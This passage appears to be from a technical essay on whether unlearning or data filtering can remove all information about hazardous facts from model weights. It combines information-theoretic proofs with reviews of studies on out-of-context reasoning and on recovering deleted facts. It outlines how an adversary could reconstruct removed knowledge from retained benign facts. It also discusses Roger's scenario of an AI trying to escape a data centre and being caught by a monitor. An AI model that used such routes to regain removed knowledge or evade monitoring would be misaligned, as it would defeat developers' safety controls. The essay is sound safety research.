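The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. If all 100 hints came from the same flawed experiment, they would be right or wrong together, and the majority would be right only 60% of the time. Errors in actual scientific evidence are partly correlated, since separate laboratories often use the same instruments and theories.

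Errors in the model do little to hide the target. If the model reproduces each hint correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the target, each recovered hint points the right way 58% of the time. A majority vote of the hints is then still right about 95% of the time. To reduce the vote to an even chance, a developer would need to damage a considerable part of the model's knowledge of the subject.

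### Targets that follow from the benign facts

Benign facts can also settle the target completely. Suppose that, in the example with four solvents and four temperatures, the model also retains ordinary data on the temperatures at which the ingredients break down, and that these rule out all but one of the four remaining combinations. Now the reader can deduce the answer from B, so H(T|B) = 0 and

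I(T;W) ≥ I(T;B) = H(T) = 4 bits

All the information about the target leaks, although no sentence in the training data ever stated it.

Logicians have studied what a person must give up to stop believing something that follows from their other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that George is a criminal and that he is a mass murderer. They can't give up the first belief and keep the second, because every mass murderer is a criminal. If the unwanted conclusion follows from several beliefs together, the person must give up at least one of them, but logic alone does not determine which. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, which would usually mean giving up a single observation before a law of nature.

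A developer trying to remove the target would probably also delete the breakdown temperatures before deleting thermodynamics. But if thermodynamics and the remaining measurements imply those temperatures, deleting them does not remove the information. The developer must keep deleting until the remaining facts no longer imply the answer. Even then, those facts may make some answers more probable than others, which would violate the zero-information definition.

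The extreme case is a model that retains only the fundamental laws of physics. In a 1929 passage that the University of Rochester reprints, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. If he was right, a few pages of a physics textbook contain, in the information-theoretic sense, the answer to any question that those laws and a few constants settle. A model that could state the laws would give someone who didn't already know them full information about every such answer.

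### Undrawn inferences and filtered data

The proof holds even if the model contains the solubility tables but has never derived from them which solvent the process needs, as may well be the case. The model only has to store the facts, because the reader can do the reasoning after recovering B. A printed chemistry handbook would also fail the zero-information test for this process, although it does no reasoning.

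Logicians usually represent a person's beliefs by a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Nobody believes all those consequences, so Isaac Levi, one of the founders of the logic of belief revision, interpreted the set as what the person is committed to believing. Mutual information similarly counts every conclusion that an ideal reasoner could draw from the weights as information they hold. Someone who finds this unreasonable is objecting to premise 1, since the conclusion follows if one accepts the definition.

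The proof uses only the finished weights and what a reader can recover from them, so it applies equally to a model that went through unlearning, one trained on filtered data, and one whose weights someone set by hand. Data filtering therefore does not avoid the difficulty, even though the model never saw the hazardous text.

The data-processing inequality also shows how much filtering can achieve. Suppose that the filter works perfectly, so that the weights depend on the target only through the benign facts. The weights then can't contain more information about the target than those facts do, which gives I(T;W) ≤ I(T;B). If the model also lets its holder recover all the benign facts, the proof gives the opposite inequality, so

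I(T;W) = I(T;B)

Perfect filtering thus reduces leakage to the minimum possible while keeping B, and this minimum is zero only if premise 3 is false. In the solvent example, a model trained on unfiltered text might leak all 4 bits, while a perfectly filtered model that keeps the solubility tables would leak exactly 2.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point with a toy world where a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger perfectly, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. Someone can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model will reason about tigers as before. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning, which matches a model that never trained on the unwanted data, leaves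 the concepts needed to rebuild the unwanted knowledge.

The tiger example differs from the proof in that the user has to supply the definition of "tiger". The word's meaning is a convention that could have been different without any change to zebras, so the weights might hold zero information about it. The proof concerns cases in which the benign facts are evidence about the answer, so the reader needs only the weights and the ability to reason.

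### The scope of the proof

The proof shows that three things can't all be true for the same target, benign facts and probabilities: someone with the weights can recover the benign facts, those facts carry information about the target, and the weights carry none. Zero leakage therefore rules out keeping benign facts that carry information about the target, but it doesn't rule out training a model. A file of random numbers generated without reference to chemistry meets the definition for every chemical target. So does a model trained only on chess games, which may be useful to chess players. Even a chemistry model can meet the definition when the target is the founding date of an organization.

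The proof also does not explain all the damage that unlearning does in practice. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) estimates the mutual information between models' outputs, rather than their weights, and private details that the models were supposed to forget. Gradient ascent and a similar method brought this close to zero, but they also severely reduced the information in the outputs about things the models were supposed to keep. Another method retained much more of that information while still reducing the dependence on the private details, so at least some of the damage came from crude methods.

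The proof guarantees a leak of at least I(T;B), which is 2 bits in the solvent example and 4 bits when the answer follows deductively. If the benign facts carry only a millionth of a bit about the target, the guaranteed leak is also only a millionth of a bit. A leak that small would violate the definition without giving an adversary any practical help.

The relevant quantity also depends on what the reader already knows. For someone who has the solubility tables, it is I(T;W|B), and the proof sets no lower limit on it.

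Other kinds of prior knowledge can make the developer's task harder, as researchers in database privacy discovered. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should never let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that a useful database cannot meet this standard in general. In their example, a database gives the average heights of women of various nationalities. Someone who already knows that a certain person is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her exact height, even if her height is not in the data.

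Dwork and Naor's proof constructs a piece of side information for any database whose useful answers are hard enough to guess in advance. The side information is the secret, scrambled with random-looking bits extracted from those answers. It is useless alone, but anyone who gets the answers from the database can unscramble it. The same construction works for a model, so even benign facts that are independent of the target can reveal it to a reader with the right side information. Dwork and Naor admit that an adversary with this side information is "arguably contrived", and they don't recommend giving up on limiting disclosure. But they conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", so no useful mechanism can rule out disclosure to every possible adversary.

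## Evidence that harmless training data bears on hazardous facts

So far, the case for premise 3 has come from physics, philosophy and an invented problem about solvents. If the premise holds for the text that developers use, a model trained on harmless statements might work out a fact that none of them contains. A fact that a developer deletes might also follow from facts the model keeps. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly using harmless facts in place of hazardous ones, such as facts about cities and fictional families.

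### Basic knowledge and what follows from it

Shumailov and colleagues describe a toy world of cats, tigers and zebras. They call basic features such as stripes "axioms", and they call the animals that a model can define with those features "theorems". Deleting the tiger from the model leaves its axioms in place, because the definitions of other animals also depend on them.

Shumailov and colleagues see the same conflict in chemistry, where a developer may want a model that can answer high-school essay questions but can't explain how to make a bomb. Even if the developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, a user can still describe a substance with the relevant properties under another name, and a model that reasons well and has kept enough chemistry could derive a recipe. They admit that it is often hard to tell in advance which conclusions a set of benign facts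 will allow.

Their paper presents an argument but no experiments. Its division of knowledge into axioms and theorems is also a simplification, because facts often support a conclusion without proving it. Experiments are needed to test whether models can draw such conclusions from evidence scattered across their training data.

### An unknown city

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, started from the same worry that a developer who removes every statement of a hazardous fact may leave indirect evidence for it elsewhere, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. They call the ability to piece such evidence together inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out of context" means that the model saw the evidence only during training, not in the prompt. The model also has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

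In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos that identified each city only by a code name, such as City 50337. The statements gave distances and compass directions to known cities, such as 16,900 km from City 50337 to Sydney, but never linked a code to a name. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not just pick a close neighbour. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, so that the figures would not match any the model had memorized.

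One distance only places the city somewhere on a huge ring around Sydney. A second distance narrows this to the two areas where the rings cross, and a third usually rules out one of them. Each place had 5,045 training examples, and no single example was enough to identify it.

Treutlein and colleagues then asked which city each code stood for. Averaged over ten fine-tuned copies, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that had identified the five cities but couldn't match them to their codes would have scored 20%. To check for a general tendency to answer "Paris", the researchers measured how often the models gave the same name when asked about the other codes, and the correct answers consistently beat this baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also gave a 57% probability to the right local dish among five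 options, with the four wrong ones taken from nearby countries. The training examples didn't mention food, so the models must have combined the inferred location with what they had already learned about France or Japan.

Using famous cities made the task easier. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers also made Premise 3 true by choosing distances that together determine the answer. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will draw an inference that its data permits.

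### Coins, functions and hidden digits

The other four tasks follow the same plan with different kinds of hidden fact.

| Task | Training text | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Noisy distances and directions | The city behind each code | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of single tosses | How each coin is biased | Often found the direction of the bias, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
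| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | The rule behind each function | Wrote correct definitions for most simple rules, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions, with no names attached | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | Each hidden digit | 80% probability on the right digit, where guessing gives 50% |

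The coin task comes closest to measuring I(T;W) directly, as the zero-information definition requires. Half of the models were trained on a coin with a bias of 0.7 and half on one with a bias of 0.8. When asked which it was, every model preferred 0.8, so an auditor who saw only their answers could not have told the two groups apart. But the models trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly, and from those probabilities Treutlein and colleagues correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. By Fano's inequality, guesses that are right 22 times out of 24 contain about 0.6 bits of the one bit needed to identify the coin, although 24 models are too few for a precise figure.

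The coin task also shows that weak hints add up in practice. Each training document contained a single toss, which carries only about 0.01 bits of information about whether the coin's bias is 0.7 or 0.8. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that at least 122 tosses are needed to distinguish the two correctly 90% of the time.

For comparison, they put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning and asked it the same questions. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. They infer that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden values during training, rather than by recalling examples and reasoning about them when questioned. However, they did not try to optimize the prompts or let the model reason step by step.

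GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. Treutlein and colleagues warned that the ability was still unreliable, as results varied a lot between training runs and with the wording of the question. They thought models of the time were unlikely to infer anything hazardous this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning. Each hidden fact also had its own set of training examples. In ordinary training text, the evidence is mixed in with irrelevant documents, although the greater variety of that text might help.

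### Later models

Later studies have mostly used new tasks, so it is hard to say how much better newer models would do on the original five. Several report models that learned a fact that was never stated in their training data. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each copy learned to give hints about a different secret word that never appeared in its training conversations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) does the same with other words, and adds a model that had to work out from its training examples whether its user was male or female.

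Models can also learn a general pattern from narrow examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which models that had learned to choose the risky option in every example then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes another experiment, in which a model learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved as if it belonged to the nineteenth century in other ways too.

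These inferences are fairly easy, because every training example supported the same conclusion. Results on a harder task are mixed. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model conversations in one of these styles and asked for its name. GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin but mostly failed with the other two, and it became less likely to say Axolotl after seeing answers with many words that began with vowels.

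Models also draw false inferences. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces both correct and incorrect conclusions in five language models to the same tendency to associate concepts that occur together in training. The conclusion tends to be right if one concept causes the other, and is a hallucination if they are unrelated. An adversary who asks such a model for a fact it was never taught would therefore need a way to check the answer.

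### Deleted facts that other facts support

Ordinary facts can give away other facts without anyone designing them to. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues tested how often this happens. From a public database built largely from Wikipedia, they chose 200 facts that each of two models already knew. The models were versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen with 7 to 8 billion weights. After applying one of five unlearning methods, the researchers asked the model about related facts up to three steps away from the deleted one. They gave the facts it still affirmed with reasonable confidence to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and instructed it to rate from 0 to 5 how well those facts together supported the deleted one, using nothing else it knew.

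One deleted fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the Llama model gave an uncertain answer when asked about this directly. But it still affirmed that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owned Brookfield Place. These two facts alone don't establish who designed the building, but they give good reason to suspect B+H.

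Wei and colleagues scored each method by how far it reduced the judge's ratings, first with only the model's direct answer and then with the related facts. Counting the related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most of their settings, and by over 30% in more than half. In one setting, SCRUB appeared to remove 21% of the Llama model's support for the deleted facts, but only 3% once related facts were counted. Facts the model held with low confidence also contributed to the inferences.

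Three doctoral students rated 50 of the cases, and their ratings agreed well with the judge's. However, the judge could see the deleted fact and only rated how well the evidence supported it. An adversary would have to find the answer among all the alternatives, which is harder, so these scores don't measure how often an adversary would recover the fact. They are better evidence for premise 3 than for practical danger, since the premise requires only that the kept facts raise the probability of the right answer.

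*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, by some of the same researchers, illustrates how many routes can lead to one fact. It uses relationships from the Harry Potter novels and two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings may still hold the fact that Arthur is the father of both. For each model, the researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains of this kind. They found that Gemma held every link in 2,794 chains and Qwen in 3,197, or around 30 chains per fact.

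They then compared three treatments. With one of the better unlearning methods, deleting only the 100 facts from Gemma weakened the supporting chains by 39% on their scale, and 93% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. Deleting every supporting fact they could find weakened the chains by almost 100%, but only 20% of the neighbouring answers stayed the same. Deleting just enough facts to break each known chain weakened the chains by 58% and preserved 84% of the answers. The chain figures measure how well the model retained the facts in each chain. As in the earlier study, no one tried to recover the deleted fact itself.

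The trade-off resembles the one in the proof, but not all the damage was logically necessary. A model can forget who is related to whom at Hogwarts without forgetting how to reason, yet deleting all the supporting facts with two cruder methods reduced Gemma's score on a general reasoning test to zero. Qwen lost only about two points out of a hundred. The 100 facts were the best connected in the books, so a typical fact would have fewer chains to cut.

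Some tests use indirect questions to check whether a model still holds a deleted fact. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, delete the fact that Louis Joseph was a French citizen and then ask on which continent he held citizenship. A model needs the deleted fact to answer this, so a correct answer suggests that the deletion failed. It does not show that other facts imply the deleted one. Such failures are common, and how often they occur depends on the type of indirect question. One method cut a Llama model's accuracy by 64% on chained questions like this one, but by only 28% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

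### Removing the sentences that state a fact

All the unlearned models had once been trained directly on the deleted facts, so traces of that training may have survived. Training a model on text without the facts avoids this problem. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, did this with 500 facts, such as the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. They took a small model that had learned English and continued its training on Persian text. In one version they removed every Persian sentence that named both Einstein and Princeton, and likewise for the other facts. In another they removed every Persian sentence that named Einstein.

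Each test question listed the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, such as other cities in the same region. The English text still contained the facts, so the model could have carried an answer over from English. The most informative questions are therefore those the model got wrong in English.

| Persian training text | All 500 facts, asked in Persian | Facts the model got wrong in English |
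|---|---|---|
| Complete | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 30.1% |
| None (English only) | 26.0% | 24.1% |

Removing the sentences that stated the facts made little difference to the questions in the last column. Accuracy fell to the level of a model that had never read Persian only when every mention of the subject was removed. However, the gap between 30.1% and 24.4% is about a dozen questions and could be due to chance. The gap was wider, at 39.2% against 27.0%, when the wrong answers were picked at random, which makes them easier to rule out.

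Oji and colleagues are suspicious of success on the easier questions because a model can often answer them through shallow associations, for example by matching a Persian name with an Iranian city. Under the zero-information definition, these associations count fully, because a name that makes some birthplaces more probable than others carries information about the birthplace, whether or not anyone would call this knowing the fact.

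They suggest that the model learned from passages in which the subject and the answer appear in different sentences. If so, some of the facts may not have been missing. A biography can name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that he died in Princeton, and a filter that looks for both names in one sentence will miss that fact. The experiment is therefore a clear warning about sentence-level filters, but only weak evidence that other facts implied the missing ones. Filters that discard whole documents, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, would remove many such passages.

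### Models that fail to combine what they know

The strongest evidence against the idea that models readily connect facts they have learned comes from Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They invented people with names like XenoGlimmer and gave each a birth year between 1991 and 2010. They trained a Llama model with 13 billion weights on some people's birth years, and on which people were born in the same year, until it answered questions about these facts with more than 90% accuracy. After training, they asked it for the birth years of other people, which were not in its training data but followed from two facts it had learned.

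The model was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among 20 years. It was right every time when the two facts were in the prompt. Across six such tasks, it never did much better than chance from training alone, but scored between 85% and 100% with the facts in the prompt. Placing the two facts next to each other in the training text hardly helped, and neither did thousands of worked examples of the same inference. Four other models with up to 13 billion weights did no better.

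When Hu and colleagues trained the model to write down two people's birth years before answering whether they matched, accuracy rose from 51% to 94%. The same approach failed every time the model had to name a third person born in the same year. They connect this failure with the "reversal curse", in which models that have learned that A is B often cannot say that B is A.

Several differences may explain why Treutlein and colleagues got better results. Their models saw thousands of examples that all bore on one hidden fact, while the birth years depended on a single chain of two facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also stronger models, and Paris was already familiar to them, unlike XenoGlimmer. More recent models can do at least some reasoning that combines two separate facts. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the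 year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers Camilo José Cela has presumably combined the two facts without writing out any steps. Evans adds that it is often unclear whether a model has reasoned or memorized, although a model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to this question.

### Inference by the model and information in the data

A model's failure to infer a fact is no evidence that its weights or training data lack the information. In the birth-year experiment, Hu and colleagues' model could not work out the missing year, but it reliably answered questions about the two facts that determine it. An adversary could ask whether the person was born in the same year as someone else, ask when that other person was born, and combine the answers. Identifying one year out of 20 takes 4.3 bits of information, and the weights held most of those bits even though the model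 was guessing the year.

Success, on the other hand, is stronger evidence than the proof needs, because in the proof, the reader does the reasoning. When GPT-3.5 names Paris, it has done the reasoning itself, with no chance to write it out. This result is more worrying for a developer because the user doesn't have to know which facts to ask for or how to combine them.

How far these results apply to hazardous facts depends on how those facts are connected to harmless ones. The sibling relationship follows from the meaning of the word, and the distances to City 50337 determine its position geometrically. A step in a hazardous process will seldom follow so directly from a textbook, and the evidence for it is likely to be thinner and less consistent than 5,045 statements about one city. Success on these tasks may therefore overstate what a model would infer about such a step from ordinary training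 data.

For premise 3, the stand-ins may err in the other direction, by understating how much harmless data reveals about a hazardous fact. Where someone died is largely an accident of history, like the founding date of an organization, and Oji and colleagues could bring their model close to ignorance of it by removing every mention of the person. A reaction temperature has no single name to search for, and the laws that determine it also govern thousands of harmless reactions. No experiment described here measures how many bits ordinary chemistry or biology carries about a particular hazardous step, and measuring this directly would require researchers to handle the hazardous fact itself. Researchers have studied closer substitutes, testing whether protein models carry over what they learn from non-viral proteins to viral ones, and what language models can still do after developers filter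 out medical text.

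## When zero leakage is possible, and whether a small leakage would do

The proof that a useful model must leak assumes that someone with the weights can recover all the benign facts. A developer could instead give up some of those facts and keep only information that reveals nothing about the target. Data privacy researchers have worked out exactly when this is possible, which is far more often than one might expect from the proof.

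### The exclusive-or of two bits

Suppose the training data (D) consists of the answers to two yes-or-no questions, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the target is whether the answers differ (the exclusive-or of two bits).

Either answer alone reveals nothing about the target, but both together determine it, as with the two coins and the note of whether they match. The developer can therefore keep half the data with zero leakage, but not all of it.

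### The perfect-privacy theorem

*On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) studies how to publish information about useful data correlated with a secret. It calls privacy perfect if the publication is statistically independent of the secret. For a model, the secret is the target, the useful data is the training data, and the publication is the weights. The weights must depend on the target only through the training data, which is the case when a developer trains on that data and adds nothing else.

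The theorem uses a table with one column for each version of the data that might have existed. Each column lists the probabilities of the target's possible answers given that version. Weights that carry information about the data make some versions more probable and others less. They leak nothing about the target if this shift leaves the probabilities of its answers unchanged. According to the theorem, a model can hold some information about the data and none about the target if and only if such a shift exists. This is equivalent to the table, treated as a matrix, having a non-trivial null space.

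For example, suppose a harmless measurement can come out low, medium or high, and the target is whether a certain process works.

| Measurement | How often it occurs | Chance that the process works |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% |
| High | 25% | 80% |

Someone who knows nothing about the measurement gives the process a 50% chance of working. Suppose a model records only whether the measurement was medium or extreme. If it was medium, the chance is still 50%. If it was extreme, low and high are equally likely, so the chance is the average of 20% and 80%, which is again 50%. The model holds one bit about the measurement and zero bits about whether the process works, but it can't distinguish a low measurement from a high one.

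This would fail if the measurement could only be low or high, because anything that made "high" more probable would also make it more probable that the process works. That explains the earlier result that two correlated yes-or-no variables allow no release at all. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* extends this to targets with any number of answers. When the data has only two possible values, the developer can keep all of it if it is independent of the target, and none of it otherwise.

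A harmless shift always exists when the data has more possible values than the target. The shift has one adjustable amount for each value of the data and must satisfy one condition for each value of the target, so there are more amounts than conditions, and some combination other than all zeros satisfies them all. In an example from Rassouli and Gündüz, the secret has two values and the data four, and the publisher can release about 0.9 of the data's 1.75 bits without revealing anything about the secret. A training set has far more possible versions than any one hazardous question has answers, so in principle a language model can nearly always hold some information about its training data without leaking the target.

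This counting argument requires finite lists of values. Rassouli and Gündüz also prove that it fails for two correlated quantities that follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), as the heights of fathers and sons roughly do. If the son's height is the secret, each possible height of the father gives a bell curve for the son's height, always with the same width but a different centre. Two different blends of these curves are never identical, so there is no harmless shift, and someone who sees only the father's height can publish nothing about it without leaking information about the son's.

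A publisher who also sees the secret can do better by subtracting the part of the father's height that the son's height predicts and publishing the remainder. With a correlation of 0.5, the remainder carries 1 bit about the father's height and none about the son's. For finite data, a publisher who sees both can always release something informative about the data that reveals nothing about the secret, unless the secret completely determines the data. A developer who knows the hazardous fact is in this position, which is why the developer in the earlier example could stop a leak by falsifying selected harmless answers, although the model was then wrong about them.

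### How much a model can keep

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, study the trade-off between useful and private information under the name "privacy funnel". One of their results limits how much a model can hold about its training data before it must leak. Since the target reaches the weights only through the data, the information that the weights carry about the data splits into two parts:

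I(D;W) = I(T;W) + I(D;W|T)

The first part concerns the target, and the second is what the weights add about the data for someone who already knows the target. The second part can't exceed the uncertainty about the data that remains once the target is known, which is H(D|T). Replacing it with this maximum gives

I(T;W) ≥ I(D;W) − H(D|T)

The earlier limit for benign facts recovered with errors is the same inequality, with the benign facts in place of the training data. A model that holds more information about its data than H(D|T) must leak the excess.

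In the exclusive-or example, the two answers together have an entropy of 2 bits. Someone who knows whether they differ still has to learn one of them to know both, so the allowance is 1 bit.

| What the weights hold | I(D;W) | Least possible leakage | Actual leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The first answer, plus the second in half of all training runs | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
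| Both answers | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Only whether the answers differ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last row shows that the inequality gives only a minimum. A model can stay within its allowance and still leak everything if it holds the target itself.

A developer also can't always use the whole allowance. In the example with three measurements, the allowance is 1.36 bits, but a model with zero leakage can hold at most 1 bit. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) shows when the two figures are equal. For a yes-or-no target, every version of the data that could occur under both answers must be equally probable under both. A low measurement is 40% likely if the process fails and 10% likely if it works, so the example doesn't meet the condition.

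For a large language model, the allowance is so big that the inequality never forces a leak. Knowing the answer to one hazardous question reduces the uncertainty about a training set by at most the few bits in that answer. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the training text of the 2024 model that Morris and colleagues describe would contain more than twenty times as much information as the model's weight file could hold. Whether a model leaks therefore depends on which facts it knows rather than how much it knows.

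### Why this rarely helps a developer

The perfect-privacy theorem treats all information about the data as equally useful. The earlier example shows why this is a problem. It has a yes-or-no target and 100 harmless yes-or-no facts, each of which independently agrees with the target 60% of the time. Whether the target is yes or no, any two of these facts match each other 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Knowing whether two facts match therefore reveals nothing about the target.

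A model could record which of the other 99 facts match the first one. It would hold about 97 of the roughly 98 bits in the data, still with zero leakage. But it could not answer any of the 100 questions, because the same pattern of matches fits both the true answers and the list with every answer reversed. A student who looked up one answer in a textbook could work out the other 99, but so could an adversary, who could then guess the target by majority vote as before.

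Zero leakage also depends on knowing the probabilities exactly. Matches between the facts would leak information about the answer if the facts agreed with the target 60% of the time when the answer is yes but 65% of the time when it is no. Any two facts would then match 52% of the time in the first case and 54.5% in the second.

Rassouli and Gündüz assume that the publisher knows the joint distribution, meaning how probable each combination of secret and data is, and so do Calmon and colleagues. For hazardous knowledge, this would require a table of how probable each answer to the dangerous question is, given every possible body of harmless science. Nobody has such a table. Anyone who compiled one would need to know the hazardous subject well, and the table would be a guide to inferring the hazardous fact from harmless ones. It would also be too large to compile, since even 100 yes-or-no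 facts have about 10³⁰ combinations.

Coban and colleagues prove that, even with the table, deciding whether a release can use the full allowance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their own method's running time roughly doubles with each additional answer the target could have.

In practice, a developer starts with the facts that users need. By the main proof, the model then leaks if those facts carry information about the target. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar trade-off for a model's answers. Limiting what the answers reveal about forbidden questions also limits what harmless users can learn from them.

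### From arbitrary facts to derivable ones

Zero leakage takes away little of a model's usefulness if nothing useful it knows bears on the hazardous fact. How much a developer has to give up depends on whether the fact is arbitrary or follows from other things the model should know.

| Fact | Harmless knowledge that bears on it | What the developer has to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly generated password | None | The password |
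| A random birthday for an invented person | None | Every statement of the birthday |
| An organization's founding date | Anniversaries and related events | Those reports as well |
| The sequence of a particular gene | The same gene in related species | Much of the genetics of those species |
| The temperature a reaction needs | Similar reactions and the laws behind them | Much of chemistry |
| The product of two large numbers | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |

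A fact's place in this order depends on how the fact came about. A password made from a pet's name and a birth year is much less arbitrary than a random one, because anyone who knows the person and how people usually choose passwords can narrow it down.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger sorts knowledge by how hard it would be for a model to rediscover. He puts virology in the hard group, along with most facts about an AI system's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it and the geopolitical circumstances. He thinks that, given enough time, a model could probably work out things such as known classes of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies and jailbreaks. He would still remove these, because a model that had to rediscover them would do much of its thinking in writing, where a monitor could catch it. He did not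 expect removal to stop a radically superintelligent system.

Roger's order differs from the table's because he measures effort. Related viruses share much of their biology, so a model that knows about the harmless ones holds some information about the dangerous ones, however hard the rest is to work out. A developer could therefore remove the dangerous part by Roger's standard and still leave some of it in the model by the zero-information definition.

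Roger also suggests training a model and then producing variants that know different things, so that a chemist could have one and a programmer another. The exclusive-or example shows a weakness in this plan when adversaries can obtain the weights. If one variant keeps the first answer and another keeps the second, each has zero information about the target, but someone with both variants has all the information.

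Roger also proposes teaching the model false facts alongside the true ones, so that it can't tell which to believe. He imagines a system trying to break out of a data centre when 90% of the vulnerabilities it knows about are fake. A failed attempt would probably expose it. The simplest version did not work in his experiments with Deeb, and even a perfect version would not meet the zero-information definition. Suppose the target is a random six-digit code, and the model holds the true code and nine false ones, all equally believable. The uncertainty falls from 19.9 bits to 3.3, so the model leaks 16.6 bits. A thief would usually fail with one attempt but always succeed with ten. Roger adds that people could catalogue the false facts or check them against an outside source.

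### Allowing a small leakage

If zero is too strict, the obvious remedy is to permit a little leakage:

I(T;W) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number of bits. This does give some protection. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, use Fano's inequality to show that anyone guessing the secret must then be wrong with a probability of at least

(H(T) − 1 − ε) / log₂(number of possible answers)

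Suppose the target is a protocol that takes 1,000 bits to specify, with every possibility equally likely, and ε is 1 bit. A guess at the whole protocol is then wrong at least 99.8% of the time.

But this guarantee covers very different situations. Suppose one unlearning procedure usually removes everything, but in one run out of 1,000 it leaves the entire 1,000-bit protocol in the weights. Its average leakage is 1,000 bits × 1/1,000 = 1 bit. A second procedure always leaves one trivial detail, such as whether the protocol has an odd or even number of steps. If both are equally likely, this procedure also leaks 1 bit. The second procedure raises an adversary's chance of guessing the protocol from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹, which makes no practical difference. The first raises it to 1 in 1,000, and if the developer publishes the weights from the one bad run, everyone who downloads them gets the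 whole protocol.

A developer trying to keep as much useful information as possible within the limit may even choose this kind of gamble. Asoodeh and colleagues describe a release rule that reveals all the data with probability ε/I(T;D) and otherwise nothing, so its average leakage is exactly ε. They prove that if the data is a single yes-or-no fact that is equally reliable whichever value it takes, no other rule gives more information about the data for the same leakage. For example, a fact that agrees with the target 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits about it. The best way to stay within a limit of 0.0029 bits is then to keep the fact in one run out of ten.

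The developer also has to choose ε. The main proof implies that ε must be at least 2 bits if the developer wants to keep the solubility tables from the solvent example. But a limit of 2 bits would also permit a procedure that leaves the complete 4-bit answer in half of all runs and nothing in the others. An adversary's first guess is right 25% of the time with the tables and 53% of the time with this procedure, so the same limit permits more than twice the risk.

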